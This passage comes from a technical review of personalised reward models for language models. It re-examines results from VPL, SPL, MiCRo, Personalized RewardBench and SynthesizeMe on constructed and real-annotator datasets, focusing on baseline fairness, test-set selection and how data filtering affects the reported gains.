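VPL's gains on UltraFeedback, 25 points and 8 points in the original experiments, disappeared, partly because the data had changed. The single model's 62% would be impossible on the original UF-P-2, where the users disagree on every pair. If the two types are equally common, a model that doesn't know the user gets at most half of the disputed choices right, so at least about a quarter of the choices in Kim and Kim's test set must have been undisputed. Kim and Kim also had about 27,800 training samples per type, several times more than in the original. On Pets, by contrast, single-model scores of 57% to 61% imply that nearly all the test pairs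 were dogs against cats.

Kim and Kim traced VPL's failure to posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns nearly the same z for every user and the reward network learns to ignore it, so the model behaves as a single reward model. They measured collapse by counting active units, the dimensions of z whose average value varies noticeably across users. On UF-P-4, with the usual context of up to eight choices, VPL had no active units with either network. With only two to four choices, 31% of its units were active on the smaller network, but it still scored no better than the single model. It also collapsed on UF-P-2 in some settings. On Pets, it separated the types with the smaller network but largely failed to with the larger one, which is why its accuracy fell from 99.7% to 75.3%.

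Collapse doesn't fully explain why VPL gains so little. On UF-P-2, about 90% of its units were active at the setting used for the table, yet it beat the single model by only a tenth of a point. The variation in z evidently didn't help predict choices.

Researchers usually blame collapse on a penalty in the training objective, weighted by β, that pulls the distribution of z toward a fixed default. Poddar and colleagues had set β to zero on UltraFeedback-P, which removes the variational part and leaves an ordinary encoder. Kim and Kim tested three small positive values, so they did not reproduce the original setting. But the penalty is unlikely to be the whole cause, because on UF-P-2 VPL collapsed at the smallest β and not at a value ten times larger. Kim and Kim suggest that collapse also happens because long, varied texts are hard to compress into one vector and because the reward network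 can already predict many choices from the response alone.

For each user, SPL also trains the encoder on an invented user who made the opposite choice in every comparison. In VPL runs that had not collapsed, Kim and Kim noticed that reversing a user's choices flipped the sign of the mean of z and left its spread unchanged, so they added a loss term that pushes the encoder toward this mirror pattern. SPL also passes z through a flow, a series of learned transformations that can turn a normal distribution into a more complicated one, and uses z to rescale each response's vector. On UF-P-4 with the larger network, the flow alone raised accuracy from about 57% to 59.1%, and adding the mirror loss raised it to 62.1%, almost as high as the full method's accuracy.

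The resulting gain over the single model is about one point on UF-P-2 and between four and five on UF-P-4, and it depends on how many of the user's earlier choices the model sees. When Kim and Kim cut the context to between two and four choices, SPL's accuracy on UF-P-4 with the smaller network fell from 61.6% to 58.1%, and its gain fell from 4.5 points to 1.2. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. This is surprising because eight choices with a quarter of them mislabeled should in principle reveal less about a user than three correctly labeled ones.

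Uneven tuning also weakens the comparison between SPL and VPL. Kim and Kim tried several values for the strength of SPL's mirror loss and the depth of its flow, and kept those with the best accuracy on UF-P-4. For VPL, they tried three values of β and did not run it with the weight its developers had used. Their results show that VPL can fail on a larger network with more data, but not how well a carefully tuned VPL would have done.

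Another rerun, in *CoPL* (2025), starts from UF-P-4 but infers each user's tastes from every pair available for that user, while VPL uses a few answers drawn from a small survey. The two accuracies aren't comparable, even though the users are the same, because CoPL's model has much more information about each user.

### How common the planted disagreements are

These experiments show that a reward model can tell planted types apart from a few choices, at least when the types differ sharply and the training succeeds. They don't show how common such types are, but UltraFeedback gives some idea of how much filtering for disagreement matters. Poddar and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the helpfulness and honesty users clearly disagreed, about 4,000 of the dataset's 64,000, or 6%. VPL's 24.9-point gain on that 6% would be a gain of about 1.6 points over the whole dataset, and perfect prediction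 of both users would gain about three. Leaving out ties would raise the share of disputed pairs, but the gain would still be far smaller than on the filtered test.

These two attributes tend to go together in a good answer, so other attributes might divide users more often. Poddar and colleagues constructed users because, in 2024, no large dataset recorded the preferences of a diverse group of people. Their test users were of the same two or four types as the training users.

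Barreto and colleagues tested on 500 users who were absent from training, drawn from the 8,192 possible combinations of thirteen likes and dislikes. They varied how alike the users were by changing the probability that a user likes any given feature. At one half, tastes are as varied as possible, and as the probability approaches one, everybody likes the same things. The single model's accuracy rose as the users became more alike, while the personalised model's accuracy hardly changed when it had at least 32 learned features. The personalised model's advantage therefore shrank from large to small as users became more alike. Estimating the advantage for a real population requires data on how alike real people's tastes are.

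## What remains when the single reward model is stronger

Several tests on constructed users kept the single reward model's accuracy near 50%, so they couldn't show what a personalised model adds to a good single model. MiCRo, a mixture reward model, is a better test case because Shen and colleagues trained the same baseline on three datasets. MiCRo's gain over that baseline ranged from one to sixteen points, mostly because the baseline's accuracy varied.

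### How MiCRo works

MiCRo uses a frozen copy of GRM-Llama3.2-3B, an existing reward model with three billion parameters, to turn each prompt and response into a vector of features. A "head" computes the reward as a weighted sum of these features. The single-model baseline has one head, while MiCRo has K heads (ten in the RPR experiments, five in the HelpSteer2 ones) and a router with 128 hidden units that sets how much each head contributes for each prompt.

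The heads and the router first learn together from ordinary comparisons. Then the heads stay fixed while the router learns from 50 comparisons per attribute, each with a written criterion placed before the prompt. For each of these comparisons, the Hedge algorithm multiplies every head's weight by exp(−loss/τ), where the loss measures how badly that head predicted the choice, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The router is then trained to output the new weights. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or lower, so a head whose loss is only 0.01 worse than another's has its weight cut by a factor of more than 20,000 relative to the other's, and in practice the router learns which one head best fits each criterion.

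These experiments use attributes of the responses in place of individual users. In HelpSteer2, people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Shen and colleagues treated the higher-rated response on each attribute as the preferred one, so the same two responses can appear several times with opposite labels. RPR ("reasonable preference reversal") supplies nine attributes, including clarity, factual accuracy and humour. Shen and colleagues describe both datasets as human-labelled, but Pitis, Xiao and colleagues generated RPR with GPT-4 Turbo (*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, 2024). For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo produced two responses and two criteria, with each criterion favouring a different response. In a blind check of 100 samples from each version of the dataset, people agreed with the labels at least 95% of the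 time.

### Four training and test settings

The table gives pair accuracy in per cent, averaged over the attributes of the test set. Preference-700K is a large collection of comparisons from many sources, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

| Trained on | Tested on | Single reward model | Fixed-weight mixture | MiCRo | Gain of MiCRo over single model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR (5,800 pairs) | RPR | 65.9 | 78.4 | 82.2 | 16.2 |
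| HelpSteer2 (23,500 pairs) | HelpSteer2 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 78.3 | 2.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5 | 78.4 | 81.3 | 3.8 |
| Preference-700K | RPR | 80.0 | 79.0 | 81.1 | 1.0 |

MiCRo's accuracy on RPR was between 81% and 82% whatever data its heads were trained on. The single model's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 80.0% as its training set grew, so MiCRo's advantage shrank from 16 points to one.

Training set size is probably not the only reason. A single head trained on RPR did worse on RPR than heads trained on other data, which suggests that it learned something harmful from the RPR comparisons. Four of the nine attributes (creativity, storytelling, linguistic creativity and humour) reward lively writing, and this head scored 68% to 88% on them. On scientific rigour, factual accuracy and clarity it scored 33%, 42% and 47%, all below chance. Those three attributes account for 15.1 points of MiCRo's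 16.2-point gain. The head trained on preference-700K scored between 87% and 93% on all three, so a mixture had little room to improve on it. On RPR, MiCRo was also eight points worse than the single model on storytelling and five points worse on creativity.

Gains of one or two points are close to the noise in these tests. The RPR test set has 699 pairs, so one point is about seven pairs, and sampling error alone gives each model's average a standard error of about 1.5 points. The HelpSteer2 test set is similar in size. Shen and colleagues list 873 test pairs for helpfulness, but the helpfulness accuracies they report for the single model, the fixed-weight mixture and MiCRo are all multiples of 1/185, which suggests they scored about 185 pairs. The same arithmetic implies about 800 pairs over the five attributes. Because both models are tested on the same pairs, the difference between them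 is somewhat more certain than either score, but not certain enough to settle a gain of one point.

The fixed-weight mixture scored lower than the single model in two of the four settings. This is roughly what theory predicts, because a mixture without user context can rarely pick a better response than a flexible single model. The exception is the mixture's 78.4% after training on RPR, which is doubtful because its nine attribute scores match, to four decimal places, those reported for the mixture trained on HelpSteer2 and tested on RPR. Two models trained on different data are unlikely to agree on all nine, so one row is probably a copy of the other. When Shen and colleagues repeated the RPR experiment with a larger backbone, the fixed-weight mixture scored 60.6% and the single head 62.2%.

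### The larger backbone and a better single head

With the larger backbone, GRM-Llama3-8B, the single head scored 62.2% on RPR, down from 65.9% with the smaller network, while MiCRo scored 84.4%. On the HelpSteer data, MiCRo scored 75.6%, less than one point above the single head's 74.7%.

A comparison across two papers suggests how much of the 22-point gap on RPR comes from the baseline. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, trained one linear head on a different 8B reward model with about 550,000 comparisons. Several of MiCRo's developers worked on that paper too. It covers five of the nine RPR attributes, and the reported accuracies fit test sets of the same size as MiCRo's. Over those five attributes, the accuracies were:

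| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single head of Shen and colleagues, 8B | 72.2% |
| Single head of Luo and colleagues, 8B | 85.3% |
| MiCRo, 8B | 86.6% |

MiCRo beats the first head by 14.5 points and the second by 1.3. The backbones differ, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the result agrees with the one for preference-700K.

Shen and colleagues also tested MiCRo on RewardBench, a general benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning comparisons that doesn't involve personal taste. MiCRo scored 88.7% and their single head scored 87.4%. The Hugging Face model card for one release of the same 3B reward model lists a score of 90.9% with its original head. Another release scored 85.8%, and Shen and colleagues don't say which they used, although they call it the best open 3B reward model. If they used the stronger release, replacing its head lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and the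 mixture recovered only 1.3 of them.

### Choosing the best head on the test set

The largest improvement reported in the paper, 40.0% on RPR, comes from the first stage, before the router has seen any criteria. It is a relative increase, from 65.9% accuracy to 92.1%, or 26 points. To get the 92.1%, Shen and colleagues scored all ten heads on each attribute and kept the best one, so clarity might use head 4 and storytelling head 7. They chose the heads on the same test pairs they used to report the accuracy.

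This procedure favours any model with several heads, for two reasons. First, some heads score well by luck. If ten heads guessed at random, independently of one another, the best of them on each attribute would average about 59% on test sets of this size. Second, and more important here, choosing a head for each attribute gives the model information about what the user wants. Suppose the single reward model is given a second head, a copy of the first with all its weights reversed, so that it always prefers what the first rejects. The pair has learned nothing new, but the reversed head is right on 67% of the scientific-rigour pairs and 58% of the factual-accuracy pairs. Choosing the better head for each attribute raises the average from 65.9% to 72.0%.

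MiCRo's heads did learn opposing preferences. Head 2 was right on 4% of the factual-accuracy pairs and 78% of the linguistic-creativity pairs, while head 3 scored 96% and 13%. This is evidence that the mixture found a real division in the data. The heads were also useful without being chosen by their full test scores. When Shen and colleagues reweighted them using a handful of labelled pairs per attribute, accuracy on RPR reached 89.7%. The router, which has to work from the written criterion, reached 82.2%. The 92.1% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the heads' accuracy with perfect routing than to the accuracy a user would get.

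Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison with a hundred heads. They took the difference between the feature vectors of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most, and made each direction a head. On their 8B backbone, the best of the hundred heads for each of the five RPR attributes beat the trained single head by between 2 and 18 points. But the single head averaged 85.3% over the five attributes, and the best average among the hundred heads was 83.9%. On their 2B backbone, where the single head was weaker, the best average among the hundred was two points higher than the single head's.

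### The shared-base ensemble as a control

If choosing among heads helps by itself, a fair test of the mixture needs a baseline with the same number of heads. Shen and colleagues used the shared-base ensemble from *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024). It puts many heads on one network and trains each on all the data with the usual loss. The heads differ mainly because each also receives the output of a small, randomly initialised network that training never changes. A hundred such heads add only 0.03% to the parameters of a 2B model.

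Without reweighting, the ensemble doesn't improve on an ordinary reward model. On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, Lee and colleagues' pretrained reward model scored 68.0% and the evenly weighted ensemble 66.3%. Reweighting the heads with a few labelled helpfulness examples brought the ensemble to 68.4%. On harmlessness, the pretrained model scored 52.2%, and reweighting with harmlessness examples raised the ensemble from 50.9% to 57.7%. Models fine-tuned on just one of the two datasets reached about 73% on that dataset. The ensemble's gains came from using examples to identify which standard applied, and they were larger on harmlessness, where the pretrained model was weaker.

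In the MiCRo experiments, Shen and colleagues evaluated the ensemble by its best head for each attribute, chosen on the test set. It scored 76.3% on RPR, ten points above the single model, though its heads were trained with the same objective. On HelpSteer2 it scored 74.4%, two points below the single model even with its heads chosen this way. After training on preference-700K it scored 80.1%, almost the same as the single model's 80.0%. When trained on RPR, MiCRo gains 16.2 points on RPR over the single model but 5.9 over the ensemble. Both methods had an advantage in this comparison, since the ensemble's heads were chosen using test labels and MiCRo's router learned from criterion-labelled examples. Still, it shows that a large part of the 16-point gain doesn't depend on mixture training.

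### Whether the single model saw the criterion

Shen and colleagues list context as supervision only for MiCRo. They also write that they placed the context before the prompt in the training and test datasets, but they do not say whether they did this for the single model too.

The scores suggest that the single model did receive the criterion at test time. Pitis and colleagues found that, without the criterion, every model they tried scored between 49% and 52% on RPR, because the preferred response in each pair reverses with the criterion. With it, existing reward models scored about 87%. The single head trained on preference-700K scored 80.0% on average and more than 90% on both humour and factual accuracy, which would be surprising without the criterion. The inference isn't certain, because Shen and colleagues used only nine attributes and may not have kept both halves of every reversed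 pair. If it is right, the baseline had the criterion in its input but hadn't been trained to use it, while MiCRo's router had 450 examples on RPR. It's also unclear where MiCRo's examples came from in the preference-700K experiment. If they came from RPR, MiCRo had examples of the same kind of data as the test and the single model didn't.

A single reward model can learn to use the criterion. Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B reward model on about 34,000 examples, some with criteria or descriptions of the user's situation. Its accuracy on RPR rose from 86.7% to 98.5%, higher than the 92.1% MiCRo reached with the best head for each attribute, though the figures come from different selections of RPR pairs. But fine-tuning a whole model takes far more labelled data than training a router on 450 examples. MiCRo's practical benefit may be that it needs few labelled examples, rather than that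 it reaches an accuracy a single reward model can't.

MiCRo with a criterion in its prompt is close to a single reward function, because its prediction depends only on the prompt, the criterion and the two responses, and one flexible network could take the same inputs. The baseline was much less flexible. Each linear head on this backbone has about 3,000 weights, and MiCRo's router adds roughly 400,000 if it takes the same features as input. Some of the gain could therefore come from extra capacity. Replacing the single model's linear head with a small network would test that.

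### Personalized RewardBench

MiCRo's attributes are general qualities, so a good general reward model can learn many of them. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to build response pairs in which general quality doesn't determine which response is better for the user. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user, from a dataset that also records what a good answer to that user should include or do. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to meet these requirements and one to avoid meeting them.

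Human raters gave both kinds of response high marks for general quality, but the preferred responses scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The gap was far larger for personal requirements, where the preferred responses scored about 4.9 and the others about 1.5. A general reward model could still get some pairs right from the difference in quality. Simple classifiers that used only style features, such as the frequency of function words, were up to 65% accurate.

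General reward models reached 70% to 75% on many of these tests without any information about the user. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72.4% and 75.9% in the three subject areas. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal requirements and common standards of good writing. When given the user's actual requirements, the same model scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, so a personalised model could gain at most 23 to 25 points over the best general one on this benchmark.

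This limit is unusually generous because the oracle had the same list of requirements that the pairs for that question were built from. A real system would have to infer them from the user's earlier questions. The result also can't be applied to ordinary prompts, because every pair here is designed so that personal requirements decide it, while many ordinary pairs have a response that most people would prefer.

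Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned personalised reward models and a plain Bradley–Terry model on choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The figures below are percentages averaged over the three subject areas. "Profile" means a description of the user.

| Method | 3B, no profile | 3B, profile | 8B, no profile | 8B, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
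| SynthesizeMe | 69.3 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 59.9 |
| GPO | 64.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 56.3 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
| PAL | 58.6 | 52.7 | 49.9 | 55.3 |

SynthesizeMe writes a persona for each user, GPO was designed to adapt to a group from a few examples, and PAL combines several shared prototype preferences.

Bradley–Terry on the smaller backbone has the highest average in the table. On the larger one, VPL with a profile beat Bradley–Terry with a profile by 5.5 points, but the Bradley–Terry model scored 7 to 11 points lower at 8B than at 3B. A drop that large suggests poor training settings for the larger backbone, although Ma and colleagues interpret it as evidence that scale matters less for personalisation. InternLM2, a general 7B reward model, averaged 70.9% on the same test with no profile and no fine-tuning for this task, and none of the fine-tuned personalised models did better.

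These results are weak evidence against the personalised designs themselves. VPL is meant to infer a user's taste from several choices, but the benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues gave it a written profile instead. They also replaced PAL's learned weights for each user with a network that predicts the weights from the user's recent posts. By their description, the Bradley–Terry model still received some user context in the "no profile" condition, and the other condition added a generated persona.

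### What equal tuning requires

Differences this small mean little unless both models were trained and tuned equally. The models should start from the same backbone with the same layers frozen, and learn from the same data, including any labelled examples used for adaptation. They should have a similar number of trainable parameters, so that extra capacity can't explain the result. Researchers should try as many settings for the baseline as for the new method, and choose among them on data other than the test set. They should also train both models several times from different random seeds and report the spread.

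The number of settings tried can matter as much as the method. If changing the settings moves a model's score randomly, with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten settings will score about 1.5 points above the average, even if none is really better. This is larger than MiCRo's gain over the single head trained on preference-700K. Choosing the setting on separate data removes that advantage from the reported score, but it doesn't help a baseline whose developers tried only one setting.

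| Condition | MiCRo against the single head | Personalised models against Bradley–Terry in Personalized RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | Yes | Yes, at both sizes |
| Same data | Same first-stage pairs, but only MiCRo's router had criterion-labelled examples | Same Chatbot Arena data, with user information in different forms |
| Similar parameters | No | No, the designs differ |
| Same search budget | Not shown: K and τ varied by dataset for MiCRo, with no search reported for the single head | Not shown across methods |
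| Separate selection set | No for the best-head result, and none described for K or τ | Not described |
| Several seeds for both | Five runs for the router, none reported for the single head | One figure per method |

The shared-base ensemble and the fixed-weight mixture in the MiCRo experiments come closer to meeting the parameter condition, since they have the same number of heads as MiCRo. Shen and colleagues also varied K and found that accuracy was stable once there were enough heads. This makes a lucky choice of K less likely to explain the result, although the accuracies they plotted were from the test sets. Over five router runs on the 8B backbone, the standard deviation of MiCRo's average accuracy was below one point on both test sets, but this doesn't include variation from retraining the heads or the baseline.

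Luo and colleagues used the same frozen backbone and data for their single head and their hundred components. Their comparison by attribute fails the selection condition because they chose the best component on the test pairs. Lee and colleagues' ensemble has almost the same number of parameters as the pretrained model it starts from, but it adapts to labelled examples from the target task that the pretrained model never sees. Comparing the ensemble with a single head retrained on those examples would show whether the ensemble is a better way to use them.

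## Reward accuracy on data from real annotators

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided how often their annotators would disagree and how consistently they would choose. With real people, both have to be estimated from a dataset that keeps an annotator identifier with every choice. The public datasets that do this contain rather little information about each person, and some well-known results on "human" datasets use labels generated by a model.

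### What the datasets record

PRISM, released in 2024, collects the preferences of people around the world, with a focus on values and controversial opinions. Each person started five or six conversations with language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. Researchers turn the ratings into comparisons by pairing the responses within each turn. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and pick one. In the TL;DR dataset of Reddit summaries, by contrast, several annotators compare the same two summaries of a post, and the data include each annotator's identifier.

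| Dataset | People | Choices per person | Who supplies the prompt | Several people judge the same pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,396 | about 49 pairs | the annotator | no |
| Chatbot Arena | 13,383 | about 2.5 | the annotator | no |
| TL;DR, five busiest annotators | 5 | thousands | Reddit posts | yes |

The first two rows use the counts from before any filtering that Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) give in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) give lower counts in *Drift*, with 19.5 choices per person for PRISM and 2.7 for PersonalSum, another human dataset. They wanted to test on people with more than 50 pairs each and settled on six PRISM users.

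Even 49 pairs contain less information than 49 independent comparisons, because one person's ratings of four responses, say 80, 60, 40 and 20, produce six pairs. The pairs also cover only five or six topics. Ryan and colleagues saw the effect when they gave a 70-billion-parameter model more of each user's past choices. On Chatbot Arena, its accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each additional choice, up to fifteen choices. On PRISM it didn't rise in the same way, probably because more choices there mostly meant longer conversations about the same subject.

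Since PRISM and Arena users write their own prompts, almost every pair of responses has only one judge. Researchers therefore can't count how often people disagree (d in the gain formula) and have to infer it from how much a personalised model improves on a single one. The prompts also carry some information about the person. If people who ask for legal advice tend to like long answers, a single reward model can learn that from the prompt, without a user identifier.

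A theorem by Barreto and colleagues bears on whether many people with few choices each is a bad way to collect data. It bounds the gap between a fixed model's average loss on the training choices and its average loss over the whole population. Let m be the number of annotators and n the number of choices from each, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For large m, the bound is approximately

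gap ≤ √( (2 ln(2/δ) / m) · (V_within / n + V_between) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. V_within measures how much the loss varies among one person's choices, and V_between how much the average loss varies from person to person. Extra choices per person reduce only the first term. Suppose V_within is four times V_between and there is money for 10,000 labels. Asking 1,000 people for ten choices each gives a bound about 2.7 times smaller than asking 100 people for a hundred each.

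By that standard, the choices in PRISM are spread well across people, and those from the five TL;DR annotators are spread poorly. But the bound covers only the gap between training loss and population loss, and it doesn't give the lowest loss a model could reach. It is smallest when each person makes one choice, and such a dataset would be useless for training VPL's encoder, which needs several choices from the same user.

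### Five people comparing summaries

Several people judged the same TL;DR pairs, so Dong and colleagues could compare each annotator with the group. Each of the five annotators agreed with the majority vote between 81% and 87% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. Five people flipping coins would each match the majority 69% of the time. Still, personal taste can explain only a limited share of the choices, particularly if people repeat their own choices no more than 90% of the time.

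Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on this dataset and two constructed ones, starting from Llama-2-7B. Two of them, an existing reward model used unchanged and a single reward model trained on everyone's choices, use no user information. The others were VPL, GPO, a separate model per user, a single model with the user's identifier written before the prompt, a language model shown the user's three most similar past choices, and Personalized RM, which learns an embedding for each user identifier. Its loss is a weighted sum of the loss for predicting the choice from the user's embedding and the loss for predicting it for a generic user, so that users with little data can benefit from everyone else's.

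| Dataset | Annotators | Majority vote matches a user's choices | Single reward model | Personalized RM | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | constructed, with opposed preferences | 51–59% | 49% | 86% | 37 |
| Personal-LLM | constructed, eight reward models | 33–93% | 74% | 88% | 14 |
| TL;DR | five people | 81–87% | 64% | 68% | 4 |

The abstract's claim that methods can differ by 36% when users strongly disagree refers to the P-SOUPS row, where the rounded figures differ by 37 points. On the human data, Personalized RM gained four points over the single model, which scored 64%. VPL also scored 64%, the separate models scored 62%, and GPO scored 59%. The reward model that Dong and colleagues had not trained on TL;DR scored 65%, higher than every trained method except Personalized RM.

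The four-point gap also depends on the size of the training set. Personalized RM was two points less accurate than the single model with 1,000 samples, six points more accurate with 10,000, and four points more accurate with 35,000. These are single figures without intervals. The test annotators are the same five people whose choices were in the training set, so the result doesn't show how accurate the model would be for new users.

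On TL;DR, the single model falls 17 to 23 points short of the majority vote. A single reward function that reproduced the majority's choices would gain several times what Personalized RM gained, without distinguishing between annotators. Some of the shortfall comes from the counting effect described above, but much of it probably reflects how hard it is to learn what people in general want from a summary. If so, better data or a larger network for the single model would help more on this dataset than personalisation.

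Dong and colleagues tested adaptation to new users on Personal-LLM, whose users are reward models. With 30 choices from each new user, GPO reached 83% accuracy, against 74% for the single model and 85% for individual models that had the user's full data. Personalized RM had the best average accuracy on the dataset, but it reached only 57% for User 8, whose choices matched the majority only a third of the time. For that user, the single model reached 35%, a separate model 71%, and GPO 81%.

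### The safety cost

Dong and colleagues also warn that personalisation can lower safety by up to 20%. They took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, trained it further on each dataset, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions before and after. They give detailed results for three kinds of further training.

| Dataset | Before | Single reward model | One model with identifiers | One model per user |
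|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 92% | 70% | 70% | 82% |
| Personal-LLM | 92% | 83% | 83% | 88% |
| TL;DR | 92% | 87% | 93% | 93% |

The single reward model, which isn't personalised, and the model with identifiers, which had failed to learn anything personal on P-SOUPS, had the largest fall, 22 points. The per-user models lost less than the single model on every dataset. The loss therefore seems to come from further training on choices unrelated to safety, and it grows as those choices become more contradictory. With the human choices in TL;DR, the two personalised versions lost nothing. Personalisation could still be unsafe, because a real user might prefer unsafe answers and a personal reward model would learn that preference. These experiments didn't test that case.

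### PRISM and Arena after filtering

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from PRISM and Chatbot Arena to compare personalised reward models on real users. Many Arena visitors ask questions with one right answer, and many pairs contain one good response and one nonsensical one, so the researchers discarded most of the data in three steps. They first kept only people with at least five pairs. GPT-4o-mini then removed conversations about which reasonable people would be unlikely to disagree. This filter was right on 83% of the examples the researchers had labelled by hand. Finally, five language models judged each remaining pair in both response orders, and the researchers dropped the pairs on which all five agreed.

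| Step | Chatbot Arena pairs (people) | PRISM pairs (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| At least five pairs per person | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Conversation open to disagreement | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Five judges not unanimous | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

After the filters, the test users were 89 of the 131 people on Arena and 378 of the 723 on PRISM (the PRISM total comes from elsewhere in the paper). The first 70% of each user's choices, in chronological order, were available as context, and the last 30% were the test set.

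SynthesizeMe, a method from Ryan and colleagues, turns a user's past choices into a written prompt. A language model guesses why the user made each choice and predicts which response the user picked. The method discards the explanations that led to a wrong prediction. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the choices and keeps the explanations that best predict other choices by the same user. The language model writes a short persona from those explanations, and the method uses the persona to select the most informative past choices as examples. The persona and examples then go into the prompt of whichever model judges the responses.

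The table gives pair accuracy on the filtered test pairs, with 95% intervals. The single reward model is a Bradley–Terry model that Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned on choices from the same dataset.

| Method | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 69.0 ± 5.3 | 68.3 ± 5.5 | 71.5 ± 5.1 | 61.7 ± 1.7 | 64.3 ± 1.7 | 63.5 ± 1.7 |
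| Single model plus persona | 69.0 ± 5.5 | 67.3 ± 5.5 | 72.2 ± 5.3 | 61.5 ± 1.8 | 63.1 ± 1.7 | 64.0 ± 1.7 |
| Single model plus persona and examples | 66.5 ± 5.5 | 69.7 ± 5.3 | 72.2 ± 5.3 | 61.2 ± 1.7 | 62.7 ± 1.7 | 63.4 ± 1.7 |
| PAL | 60.6 ± 5.6 | 56.7 ± 5.8 | – | 56.8 ± 1.8 | 54.2 ± 1.7 | – |
| VPL | 56.7 ± 5.8 | 54.9 ± 5.7 | – | 58.3 ± 1.8 | 58.2 ± 1.8 | – |
| GPO | 53.9 ± 4.1 | 56.7 ± 4.1 | 58.1 ± 4.1 | 55.3 ± 1.3 | 56.5 ± 1.2 | 55.7 ± 1.2 |

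The single reward model beat VPL, PAL and GPO at every size, by 8 to 15 points on Arena and by 3 to 10 on PRISM. This is not a fair test of the designs, because the single model had far more data. It doesn't need a history for each person, so it could learn from the unfiltered datasets, which have about 23,000 training choices from Arena and 43,500 from PRISM. The benchmark's own training split has 23 Arena users and 280 PRISM users. Tuning probably didn't favour the single model, because Ryan and colleagues tried a range of settings for VPL and GPO on the validation users but used fixed settings for the single model.

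Adding personas to the single model is a cleaner comparison, since both versions were trained on the same choices. The changes in accuracy range from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 1.4, all well inside the intervals. The fine-tuned accuracies on Arena are all multiples of 1/284, which suggests a test set of 284 pairs, so a gain of 1.4 points there is four pairs. Only about 4,200 of the Arena training choices and 25,900 of the PRISM ones came from people with enough history to write a persona, so the rest of the training data had none. Ryan and colleagues recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for models that haven't been fine-tuned as judges.

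When Llama-3.3-70B judged the pairs with no fine-tuning, the best SynthesizeMe prompts raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Arena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. Across seven other models from three companies, the prompts helped in 12 of 14 tests, usually by one to three points. But the fine-tuned single model scored 71.5% and 63.5% on the same pairs without any information about the user. This suggests that on these disputed pairs, a judge mostly lacked knowledge of what each site's users generally like.

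The personas contain some real but limited information about people. When they signed up, PRISM users wrote a sentence or two about what they want from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged that a persona from the 70B model strongly matched its own user's statement 56% of the time, and a random user's statement 46% to 47% of the time.

### How the filters change the gain

Filtering for disagreement should raise d and therefore the gain a test can show. Among people with at least five pairs, the second and third filters kept 13% of the Arena pairs and 32% of the PRISM pairs. If personalisation did not improve accuracy on the discarded pairs, the 1.4-point gain on Arena would shrink to about 0.2 points across all the pairs those people compared. Ryan and colleagues don't report accuracy on the unfiltered pairs, so the actual effect of the filters is unknown.

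The filters could also make the gain smaller. Pairs that divide five judges are often close calls, where people are less consistent, which raises e and reduces what any model can gain. The last filter also removes a pair as a mistake or a prank when the user picked the response that all five judges rejected. Some of those users surely were careless, but others may have had unusual tastes, and a personalised model would have been most useful for predicting their choices.

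Llama-3.3-70B was both one of the five judges that selected the pairs and one of the judges later tested on them. The filter dropped every pair on which all five agreed, including many that Llama-3.3-70B would have got right. Its starting score of 57% is therefore lower than it would be on ordinary Arena conversations, which left SynthesizeMe more room to improve it.

### Human prompts with simulated labels

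Some results on PRISM use simulated judgements instead of human choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* describes PReF, which models each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared base rewards. PReF finds the base rewards by factorising a table of judgements with users as rows and response pairs as columns. This works only if many users have judged the same pairs, and in PRISM they haven't. The researchers therefore kept PRISM's prompts and responses and had a language model play the users, which gave 50 judgements per prompt. They followed an earlier protocol whose developers report a high correlation with human preferences.

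The PReF evaluation held out both the test users and the test prompts, which is stricter than most work in this area. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF beat the single reward model by 10% to 15% in AUC, which measures how well a model's scores separate preferred from rejected responses (guessing scores 50%). This is good evidence that PReF can recover a profile from a few answers, but much weaker evidence about PRISM's real participants, because a language model playing a role applies its profile far more consistently than a person applies their taste. The finding that about six base rewards were enough on PRISM has the same limitation, since it describes the variety in the role-play.

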